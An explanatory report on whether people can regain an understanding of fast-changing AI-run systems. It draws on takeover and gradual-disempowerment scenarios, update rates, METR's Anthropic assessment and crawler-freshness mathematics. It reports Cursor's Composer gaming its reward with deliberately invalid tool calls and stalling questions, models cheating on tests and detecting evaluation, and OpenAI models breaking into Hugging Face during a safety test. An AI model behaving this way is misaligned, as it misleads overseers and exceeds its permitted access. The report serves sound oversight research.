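# Regaining human understanding of AI-run systems that keep changing

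## What counts as understanding an AI-run system again?

An AI-run system is an activity in which AI makes most of the decisions. The term covers the models, the software and tools around them, and the people and other systems they act on. Since at least 2019, researchers who study the risks of AI have worried that people could come to rely on such systems, stop understanding how they work, and never regain that understanding. Whether people could regain it depends on what "understanding" has to include and how fast the system changes while they study it.

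The running example is an invented lender that makes a few thousand small loans a day. One model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and another sets the interest rate. Several agents, meaning AI programs that carry out a task over many steps with the help of tools, read bank statements, chase missing papers and negotiate with the agents that brokers now send on applicants' behalf. Staff retrain both models every three weeks on new repayment records. Between retrainings, they rewrite the agents' instructions and add tools, often because another AI recommended it. Three years ago, half a dozen employees could together explain why the lender had turned somebody down. Today they can't, even though they can open the instructions, the logs and the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) whenever they like.

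These employees have lost comprehension, which is the ability of some group of people to predict what a system will do, explain why, and say what a given change to it would do. People can have one of these abilities without the others.

### Prediction, explanation, intervention

Prediction is the easiest to score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, proposes a measure of how much an explanation helps people forecast a model's behaviour on cases they have not seen:

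Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If loan officers correctly predict 70 out of 100 decisions unaided and 82 after reading an explanation, the explanation scores 0.12. That score measures how much the explanation helped, and is only weak evidence of how well the officers understand the lender. If the lender approves nine in ten applicants, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. A serious prediction test has to focus on harder cases, such as refusals, new kinds of applicant, and decisions from the week when the brokers' agents try a new tactic.

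Explaining an output means giving the reasons behind it. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) calls the inability to do this "Humphreys opacity", which occurs when the responsible person cannot follow the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in a timely manner. Timeliness matters because if analysts need five weeks to work out why the lender refused an applicant, the lender will already have replaced the model they are explaining.

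Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, is the main technical way to get explanations of this kind. It may have a limit unrelated to speed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) asks whether models develop stable internal distinctions that affect their outputs but don't map cleanly onto human concepts. The lender's model might sort applicants by something that only overlaps with "irregular income", which would make that phrase a loose translation. How often this happens is an open question. One partial check, also from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is to test whether different people interpret an explanation the same way, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance. High agreement means the explanation is clear, but it could still be false.

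The intervention test is about the effect of a change. Suppose analysts notice that people who apply after midnight get refused more often. They can use this pattern to predict refusals, but deleting the time stamp from the application form may not reduce them, because the model may be responding to something else that late applicants share. To pass the intervention test, the analysts need to know what causes the refusals. The nearest published measure is again from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which compares how often people fix a model's errors with and without an explanation. This measure is narrower than the intervention test, because an engineer can fix an error by trying patches until one works and learn little about what the patch did elsewhere.

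*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher at a frontier laboratory who set out three milestones in the loss of understanding. People might be unable to understand how a model works at all. The model might stop reasoning in a written chain of thought that people can read. Or it might achieve things in ways so far beyond people that its best attempt to explain them would fail, as explaining a language model to a ten-year-old would. Even in that last case, the worst for explanation, people could still be able to predict what the model does. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping out of human* reports that the researchers Horvitz and West use "operational opacity" for the situation in which people can see and measure outcomes while the mechanisms behind them get harder to interpret. The lender's managers,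 for example, know their default rate to a decimal place but can't say what makes it rise or fall.

### Who needs which ability

A banking regulator needs prediction and intervention most. Officials want to know whether losses will pile up, whether refusals will fall on one group of people, and what would happen to both if they ordered the lender to drop a data source. They also need explanation when they want to rule something out, because a thousand test cases can't exclude a rule that only applies to the next one. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a central difficulty for regulation is whether interpretability can support credible claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent. The paper considers this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

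The lender's engineers change the system for a living, so they need to know what effects their changes will have. They care about explanations mainly as a way to learn this.

An applicant who has been refused a loan needs an explanation of that decision and some intervention knowledge, namely what would have to be different for the answer to be yes. A forecast of the lender's average behaviour is of little use to her. European law already points towards such explanations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* notes that the EU AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, and that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. That right is less useful if the person who intervenes cannot find out why the model rejected the application.

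### Understanding that no one person has

No single employee has to pass all these tests, or even one of them. Suppose the lender wants to know what would happen to seasonal workers if it removed the tool that reads bank statements. The data engineer knows that the repayment model would then fall back on the income people declare. The modeller knows that scores drop when income is only declared, and the pricing lead knows which interest band the lower scores lead to. Someone in customer service knows that seasonal workers who get an offer in that band usually turn it down. Together, the four answers give the lender a correct forecast that none of the four employees could have made alone.

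The arrangement works as long as people know whom to ask and each answer fits the next. It has a serious weakness in a changing system, because people's knowledge dates from different times. If the engineer's knowledge is from June and the modeller's is from March, their combined account describes a version of the lender that never existed. Both may have done careful work, but the error goes unnoticed because nobody checks whether their accounts cover the same period.

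Regaining understanding means that some group passes the three tests for the version running now, well enough for the purpose at hand. The group doesn't have to pass them perfectly, since human loan officers could never fully explain their own judgement either.

Two quantities help track understanding as a system changes. Currency of knowledge is the share of a system's parts whose latest study still describes them as they are now. If the lender has 60 parts and the latest studies still fit 45 of them, currency is 75%. Carry-over is the share of findings about one version that still hold for the next. Currency can be high while carry-over is low. An update that alters a single part lowers currency only from 60 out of 60 to 59, but if most of the findings were about how other parts depend on that one, carry-over may be poor.

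### Ways a system changes, and ways to hold it still

Retraining changes a model's weights through further training, while restructuring changes what surrounds the weights: instructions, tools, memory, code, and the division of work among agents. Auditors who check only that the weights are the same as last month's will miss restructuring, which happens far more often than retraining at the lender. Restructuring also includes changes in how agents communicate with each other. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that Horvitz and West worry this communication could drift away from language and reasoning familiar to people. They call the result "interactional opacity", where the agents' behaviour stays coherent among themselves but becomes harder for outsiders to interpret.

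Continual learning is retraining a system while it is in use, so that no fixed version exists between updates. The lender doesn't do this yet. If its repayment model adjusted itself after every instalment, the lender couldn't tell an applicant exactly which version of the model it had used to refuse her unless somebody had saved a copy at the time of the decision.

People who want time to study such a system have three broad options. Freezing means stopping all changes to the live system for a time, whether or not it keeps running. The lender could freeze its models and agents and still make loans. Versioning means saving labeled, runnable copies as the system changes, with records of what changed. Slowing means lowering the rate of change or requiring a wait between changes. The lender might move from an update every three weeks to one a quarter. It could also combine these options.

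All three are harder than they sound because the definition of an AI-run system also includes borrowers and brokers. The lender can't freeze them, and a saved copy of its software doesn't include them.

### Where the worry comes from

The best-known early statement is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, such as reported crime or profit, than at reaching the goals those numbers stand for. In his first scenario, people notice the gap for a while and correct it with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. As the system grows more complex, making these corrections becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly", so people leave that to trial and error too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and states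 that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. In a second, more violent scenario, AI systems that seek influence become entrenched, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.

In the comments under the post, Christiano wrote that his median outcome was people solving the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was not predicting this scenario. He also wrote that once things had gone badly wrong, seeing the deep problem would mean engaging with facts "beyond human comprehension". Carl Shulman replied that such halfway states seemed unstable to him, because either people have AI that is fairly well aligned with their intentions and use it at once to reverse the damage, or they have lost the power to reverse anything and continue toward near-total loss of control. If Shulman is right, a long period of muddled dependence is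 unlikely, and the outcome depends largely on whether AI can help people recover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they eventually lose the ability to roll the change back, partly because almost all of the "people" doing anything would not want it reversed.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) told the story through companies. Firms adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". One of them builds an engineering tool that upgrades the management software. By now, the firms' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters". The firms stop using human-run banks because they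 are slow, and auditors learn little because there is no paper trail.

Critch also wrote a variant in which the firms go on using banks. The banks struggle to keep up with the flow of transactions, some of them automate heavily to cope, and governments demand more regular and detailed reports from the firms and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they cannot achieve one without civil war. Critch's point is that competitive pressure produces the same ending whoever carries out each step. The variant also helps to distinguish failing to understand the firms from being unable to stop them. The civil war would be against the firms and the people who depend on them for survival, and better reports would not remove that obstacle.

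Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, generalised the argument to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions have needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, a need that AI removes. Close oversight of AI labour may then fail, they write, because the work will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They credit this to Christiano's 2019 post, though there he wrote more about complexity than speed. They also imagine markets too complex for people to regulate, laws that citizens cannot follow without AI assistance, and reviews that rely on more AI to check AI decisions. The end state they describe is an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, though they believe people can still intervene today.

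### From stale knowledge to permanent loss

These are all arguments and stories, without measurements. Their case for irreversibility rests mostly on power and incentives. A narrower underlying claim concerns knowledge. If people's understanding goes out of date faster than they can rebuild it, they may lose it permanently, even though they can inspect every part of the system.

This could happen at the lender. Suppose its analysts can study six of the 60 parts a week, so a full pass takes ten weeks. In that time the lender retrains its models in weeks three, six and nine, and restructures the agents more often. By the end, the analysts have 60 sound reports, but the reports describe parts from several different versions of the system. A second pass would have the same problem.

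The loss is permanent only if three other conditions also hold. Findings must carry over poorly from one version to the next, since otherwise old reports would keep most of their value. The analysts must be unable to speed up, even with AI. The lender must be unable or unwilling to change more slowly. "Permanent" here means for as long as those conditions last, which is a weaker sense than Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. A lender that can still freeze its models has a way to recover that a government facing Critch's production web lacks.

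### The case against smooth decline

In August 2026, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* criticised the gradual scenarios for leaving out society's response. His main targets are the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that reinforces the danger but neglect feedback that would check it. They treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. They also assume a fairly uniform rollout, although the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. Jedlička expects branching paths, and he thinks the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could set off a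 "social singularity", a social upheaval that redirects AI's development.

The criticism applies more directly to Kulveit and colleagues than to Christiano or Critch. In Christiano's story, populists push for reform and some states slow down, and in Critch's variant, regulators fight back and lose. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking revolts was often short-lived, but he gives a good reason to doubt that people would let their understanding of something like the lender decline for decades without a fight, and a fight might well end in a freeze.

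Jedlička's argument doesn't address the narrower claim about knowledge, because he does not discuss how quickly people can study a system that keeps changing. If protesters forced the lender to stop its updates, the analysts would have more time to study the system, but they would still have to do that work. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may end in the disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe, and that control "could still be lost permanently". He adds that some risks may become clear only when they are already deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate. In the lender's case, the resistance he expects would then arrive after borrowers, brokers and other banks had all come to rely on it.

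## How fast do these systems change, and how long does studying them take?

The lender retrains its models every three weeks, and its analysts need ten weeks to get through all 60 parts. Those numbers were only an illustration. Companies and researchers have published real ones, though seldom for change and study in the same system, so it helps to put them into a common form:

Study ratio = time a study takes ÷ time between changes

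The lender's ratio is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. A ratio above 1 means that the system changes before the study ends. Both numbers depend on what counts as a change and what counts as a study. A change could be an entirely new model, a retrained version of the one customers already use, or only a restructuring of what surrounds the model. A study could mean running last week's tests on this week's version, or finding out why that version behaves as it does, which is a much bigger job.

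### A model that can change every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains Composer, its model for carrying out whole coding tasks, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

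A cycle starts with Cursor's software recording how programmers respond to what Composer does as they work. The company collects billions of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, from these sessions and turns them into reward signals. It then calculates how to adjust all the weights and tests the new version to check that nothing has got significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so programmers may use a different version of Composer in the afternoon than in the morning.

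The shortest interval that Jackson and colleagues give is five hours, and the average could well be longer. At one update every five hours, Composer would change about 34 times a week, or 100 times between two of the lender's retrainings. Cursor updates Composer quickly because this kind of training works best with data from the version it is about to adjust. Feedback on an older version would make the training harder and raise the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where it helps.

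The individual changes seem small. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Going by those averages, most of what someone learned about Composer on Monday should still be true on Friday.

Particular habits can shift much more than the averages, though. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor used to discard training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff hadn't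 caught this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

In an early version, Composer might ask a clarifying question because the programmer's request was ambiguous. Some versions later, it might ask the same question because it had learned to avoid a penalty. An analyst's original explanation would then be out of date, even though the behaviour still looked familiar.

Composer comes close to continual learning but doesn't quite meet the definition, because each version stays fixed for a few hours and Cursor could keep a copy of it. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring ways to tailor the model to particular organisations, which could leave analysts with several Composers to follow at once. The interval between versions might lengthen as agents take on longer tasks. Users now react within an hour of a suggested edit, but feedback on longer tasks will arrive less often, and the team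 says it is adapting the method to that.

### Code that outpaces its reviewers

Restructuring is harder to time because it comes as a stream of small changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a long record of such changes at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and it "merges" when it joins the main code.

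The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, an average of about 7,000 pull requests a month, or 230 a day. Over roughly the same years, the company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, and the number of code repositories rose from about 500 to more than 1,000. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to around 90%.

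He and colleagues compared each developer's output with her own past output, because early adopters of AI were already far more productive than other developers before they adopted it. To estimate how much her output would have changed anyway, they used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Suppose a developer wrote ten pull requests a month before she took up AI and 14 afterwards, while those coworkers went from ten to 11. Her output rose by a factor of 1.4 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated gain from AI is 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 27%.

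In the real data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Under strict controls for company-wide trends, it reached 1.5 times the old level, and it reached double only after about nine months of use. The company got close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain it either, since the added pull requests were larger than before.

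The number of pull requests each reviewer handled also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the company did not have to undo or repair merged code more often than before.

If twice as much code goes in and no more of it has to come out, perhaps reviewers were spending too long on each change. But code review also spreads knowledge, as earlier research cited by He and colleagues found. A colleague who reads a change properly knows afterwards that it exists and what it does. A company could lose that knowledge without any rise in faults, so counting repairs would not reveal the loss. The evidence for such a loss here is indirect, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. Earlier findings on AI-written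 code also conflict. Some researchers found that it weakens developers' understanding, while a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later built on code written with AI's help.

This result comes from one company, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI tools and engineers could spend without limit on them. He and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper bound. The gain was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in the oldest. Restructuring might speed up much less in a bank, where much of the work depends on old code.

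### New models, and the days that testers get

Entirely new models arrive more slowly. While He and colleagues were collecting data, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These belong to two product lines, so they did not simply replace one another, but an outsider keeping up with Anthropic's strongest models had a new one to study every two or three months. The software company adopted each model some time after its release, when its own rollout reached that model.

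Outside testers usually get a model shortly before its release, and the time they have to test it seems to be getting shorter. In July 2026, some of them told the news site Axios that they had far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Axios doesn't name these testers or give a number of days, so the report shows the direction of the change but not its size.

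Testers also get less done than the number of days suggests. They often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, so they can't finish large evaluations in the time they have. They also need new tests. When every new model scores around 95% on a test, the score no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to build a harder one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

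Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and can detect when someone is evaluating them. Testers are therefore left guessing how the models would behave elsewhere. More days of testing would help with the usage caps, but it's much less clear that they would help with this problem.

Chan said that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. The number of days testers get therefore reflects how long a company was willing to wait, not how long it takes to understand the model, which could be weeks or years.

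Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outside testing should start earlier, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or in the company's own tests. Axios reported his argument a week after news of such a case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, outsiders measuring how fast these systems change should count from when a company first uses a model internally, because counting from its launch would start too late.

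### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Later that summer, one group of outsiders did see internal data on models that Anthropic had not released. Staff from the nonprofit METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

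METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the staff's use of AI. Anthropic declined a few data requests and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

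METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated the later pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

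That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before October 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Most of the METR team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

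The team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR gave these answers little weight, because someone who works faster may still have to wait for a training run.

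A pace of 1.9 means that scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, not that Anthropic is producing 1.9 times as many models. If analysts had to redo their work each time scores rose by what used to be a year's worth of progress, they would now have about six months for each round, or between four and eight months across METR's confidence interval.

New models also kept arriving while METR was at work. Its report gives codenames to three unreleased ones. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. So Model 2 was ready before the study began, and the other two finished at around the time it was running. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models.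 Those models also made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. They improved the study because METR was measuring a trend and each model added a data point, but anyone trying to explain how Model 2 works would have had two more models to explain.

METR worked from records and interviews. It did not try to explain any of the models, and it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased ones. Its eleven weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long understanding them would take. They show roughly how long it takes a small team with very good access to establish one broad fact about a fast-moving organisation, and the plausible answers still ranged from 1.3 to 3. More time may not remove all of that doubt, because much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers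 were unsure how to read it.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

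The argument against publishing what analysts learn is serious. If publishing speeds up the change they are studying, more openness could leave everyone further behind. The drawback of not publishing is that a few people at METR and Anthropic understand the acceleration better than before, while other analysts can't build on most of what those people learned and would have to start again with their own access.

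METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper, shows how late an outside finding can arrive. Anthropic published the risk report in August, covering the models it had on 15 July. The public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2", though the central estimate in the private version was only just below two. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after 15 July, and by then Models 3 and 4 had finished training. A warning about the July models is still useful in November, particularly if the newer ones are stronger, but it came too late to inform decisions in July.

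The previous round wasn't much quicker. Anthropic issued a risk report in February, and METR (2026) criticised its reasoning in a review dated 8 May.

### The two clocks together

The table compares these times. The ratios are rough, and the "about one to two months" for Anthropic's unreleased models is based on the months in which they finished training.

| System | Time between changes | Study | Study ratio |
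|---|---|---|---|
| The invented lender | 3 weeks | Analysts' full pass, 10 weeks | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, July to October 2026 | About 1 to 2 months | METR's assessment of the pace, 11 weeks | About 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Anthropic's releases, September 2025 to February 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Outside tests before release, "days" in some cases (Axios) | Well below 1 |
| Composer at Cursor | 5 hours at the fastest | Cursor's own tests, within the 5 hours | Below 1 |
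| The software company that He and colleagues followed | About 6 minutes between pull requests, on average | Code review; load per reviewer doubled | None, as load is not a time |

Only the first two rows can be compared, and only loosely. Both relate the time a complete piece of work takes to the time between new models, but the lender's analysts were examining a system's parts, while METR was measuring how fast a company moves.

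The low ratios in the next two rows are less reassuring than they look. Testers finish before the next release because they stop on a date the company sets, so giving them even less time would lower their ratio further. Cursor's tests fit inside the cycle because Cursor built the cycle around them, and they check only whether the new version does worse on tasks somebody has already thought of. Monitoring of live use, rather than these tests, caught the fall in Composer's editing rate.

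Figures from different rows of the table can't be meaningfully combined. For example, dividing METR's eleven weeks by Cursor's five hours gives a ratio of around 370, but METR wasn't studying Cursor's Composer, and Cursor doesn't make Anthropic's models.

When Anthropic or any other developer releases a new model, the models that other firms have already deployed do not change. If the lender runs its own copy of a model, that copy stays the same until the lender replaces it. If it rents the model over the internet, the supplier may change it, as Cursor does with Composer, and the lender has to find out how often. Its analysts should work from that interval and the dates of the lender's own retraining and restructuring. A regulator responsible for hundreds of lenders, each on its own schedule, has far more changes to follow.

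## How much change can analysts keep up with?

The lender's managers can't tell from the study ratio how much of what their analysts know is still right on a given day. Search engines have a simpler version of this problem. They keep copies of web pages, but the pages change without notice, and the crawler, the software that fetches them, can't visit every page every day.

*Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) calculates the "freshness" of a collection of copied pages, meaning the share of copies that are up to date on average. If the pages are the parts of an AI-run system and the copies are analysts' studies of them, freshness is the share of those studies that are still current.

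### The share that is still current

Suppose the lender has lost some of its analysts, so a full pass through its 60 parts takes 120 days rather than ten weeks. Each part changes once every 60 days on average, at random times and independently of the other parts. Let r be the rate at which each part changes, here 1/60 per day, and T the time between studies of the same part, here 120 days.

The chance that a part is still unchanged t days after an analyst studied it is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. For the lender, that is 61% after 30 days, 37% after 60 and 14% after 120. If the analysts take the parts in a fixed order, the ages of their studies are spread evenly between zero and 120 days. Averaging the chance over all those ages gives:

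Currency = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

The product rT is the average number of times a part changes between studies. In the example it is 2, so currency is (1 − 0.135) ÷ 2, or 43%.

| Each part changes, on average | Analysts study it again | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| every 60 days | every 120 days | 43% |
| every 120 days | every 120 days | 63% |
| every 240 days | every 120 days | 79% |
| every 60 days | every 60 days | 63% |
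| every 60 days | every 28 days | 80% |
| every 60 days | every 13 days | 90% |

Only the product of r and T matters, so the lender gets the same 63% by halving the rate of change or by doubling the rate of study. At that level, analysts study each part as often as it changes on average, but more than a third of their knowledge is out of date. Some parts change twice between studies while others don't change at all, and a part that has changed stays out of date until an analyst studies it again. Reaching 90% by study alone would take about nine times the present work.

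The order in which analysts study the parts also matters. If they picked parts at random, or studied whichever one someone asked about, the same effort would keep only 33% current.

To keep currency near 90%, the analysts would have to study each part every 13 days, and four out of five studies would find that the part hadn't changed. Search engines waste effort in the same way. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to unchanged pages. If the lender's staff kept a reliable record of which parts had changed, the analysts could study only those and keep currency near 90% with about one study a day instead of nearly five. At their present pace of one study every two days, however, the record would raise currency only from 43% to 50%, because one part changes every day and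 they could study only half of those.

Without a record of changes, the analysts will probably overestimate how current their understanding is, because when they return to a part, they can often see that it has changed but not how many times. In the example, 86% of their studies would find a change. Counting each of these as a single change, they would estimate one change every 139 days, when parts actually change every 60. The formula would then give a currency of 67% instead of the true 43%.

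### After a freeze ends

Suppose the lender freezes everything for 120 days while the analysts complete a full pass. On the last day, every study accurately describes its part, so currency is 100%. When the lender lifts the freeze, the parts go back to changing every 60 days and the analysts return to their usual round.

After the freeze ends, currency falls to 65% by day 30, 50% by day 60 and 44% by day 90. By day 120 it is back at its usual 43%. The analysts have then studied every part once since the freeze, so their studies have the same mix of ages as before it. Currency averages 57% over the 120 days, 14 percentage points above usual. A longer freeze would not help, because currency can't rise above 100% and would fall from there along the same path.

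Understanding could fall much further if the staff save up their changes during the freeze and release them all on the first day afterwards. At the old rate, 120 days of saved changes would alter about 86% of the parts, leaving 14% of the analysts' knowledge current. The lender would then understand less of its system than before the freeze.

A freeze can still be useful if the lender needs a full account of itself on a particular date. But it has a lasting effect on currency only if it leads to a lower r or a shorter T. For instance, if the analysts spent part of the freeze building tools that cut a full pass from 120 days to 60, currency would settle at 63%.

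### Giving up on the fastest parts

Cho and Garcia-Molina found that visiting web pages in proportion to how often they change is always worse than visiting them all equally often, unless they all change at the same rate. Analysts who can't keep up with everything may likewise do worse if they study the fastest-changing parts most often.

They explained this with an example in which a crawler can make only one visit a day and must choose between two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once. A fresh copy of the fast page will be out of date within hours, while one of the slow page may last until the next day. They roughly estimate that visiting the slow page keeps a copy up to date for nine times as long.

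In a larger example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. The schedule that keeps the largest share of pages up to date visits the first four 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 times a day and never visits the fastest-changing page. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes this as a somewhat surprising but common feature of the best schedules.

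If a part changes r times a day, a study of it provides, on average, at most 1/r days of current knowledge. At the lender, staff might rewrite the negotiating agents' instructions every two days. A study of those instructions would provide about two days of current knowledge, while a study of a part that changes every 60 days could provide up to 60. Analysts who want the most current knowledge for their effort should therefore not study the negotiating agents.

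This is uncomfortable because the parts that change fast often do so for a reason. The staff may be rewriting those instructions because the brokers' agents keep finding new ways to get cheap loans, which would make negotiation the most likely place for losses to start. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, AI raised output mainly in the newer repositories. Reviewers trying to keep the most knowledge current might read the old code and neglect the code that AI was changing most. More of their knowledge would be current than before, but they would know least about the new code.

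One remedy is to give important parts more weight. Cho and Garcia-Molina had only a preliminary result on this. They found that a page that matters twice as much should be visited more often, but not necessarily twice as often. The lender can get a rough idea by multiplying a part's importance by the average time between its changes. The negotiating instructions would then have to matter 30 times as much as a part that changes every 60 days for a first study of each to be equally worthwhile. That could be true, because the instructions set the price of every loan.

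Ignoring the advice may also make little difference. In the example with five pages, the formula gives 37.4% up to date under the best schedule and 36.5% if the crawler visits all five equally often. Using rates estimated from real web pages, Cho and Garcia-Molina got 62% for the best schedule, 57% for equal visits and 12% for visits in proportion to change. Most of the loss comes from visiting the fast-changing pages too often. A lender that studied every part of its system equally often would keep slightly less of its knowledge up to date, but would never stop studying the negotiating agents.

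The result also depends on maximizing currency, which treats a part that went out of date yesterday the same as one that went out of date two years ago. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore used a second measure, "age", which is how long a copy has been out of date. When they minimized average age for the same five pages, the page that changed fastest got the most visits, but only 1.09 a day, compared with 0.84 for the one that changed slowest. Age suits the lender better if changes build up, because a two-year-old account of the negotiating agents could be wrong about nearly everything, while one from last week may be wrong in some details.

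### Learning a rule that keeps moving

People usually learn a system's behavior from many cases, and what they learn is partly right, whereas a crawler copies a whole page in one visit. Computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much evidence a learner (a person or a program) needs, includes some results on learning a rule that changes while it is being learned.

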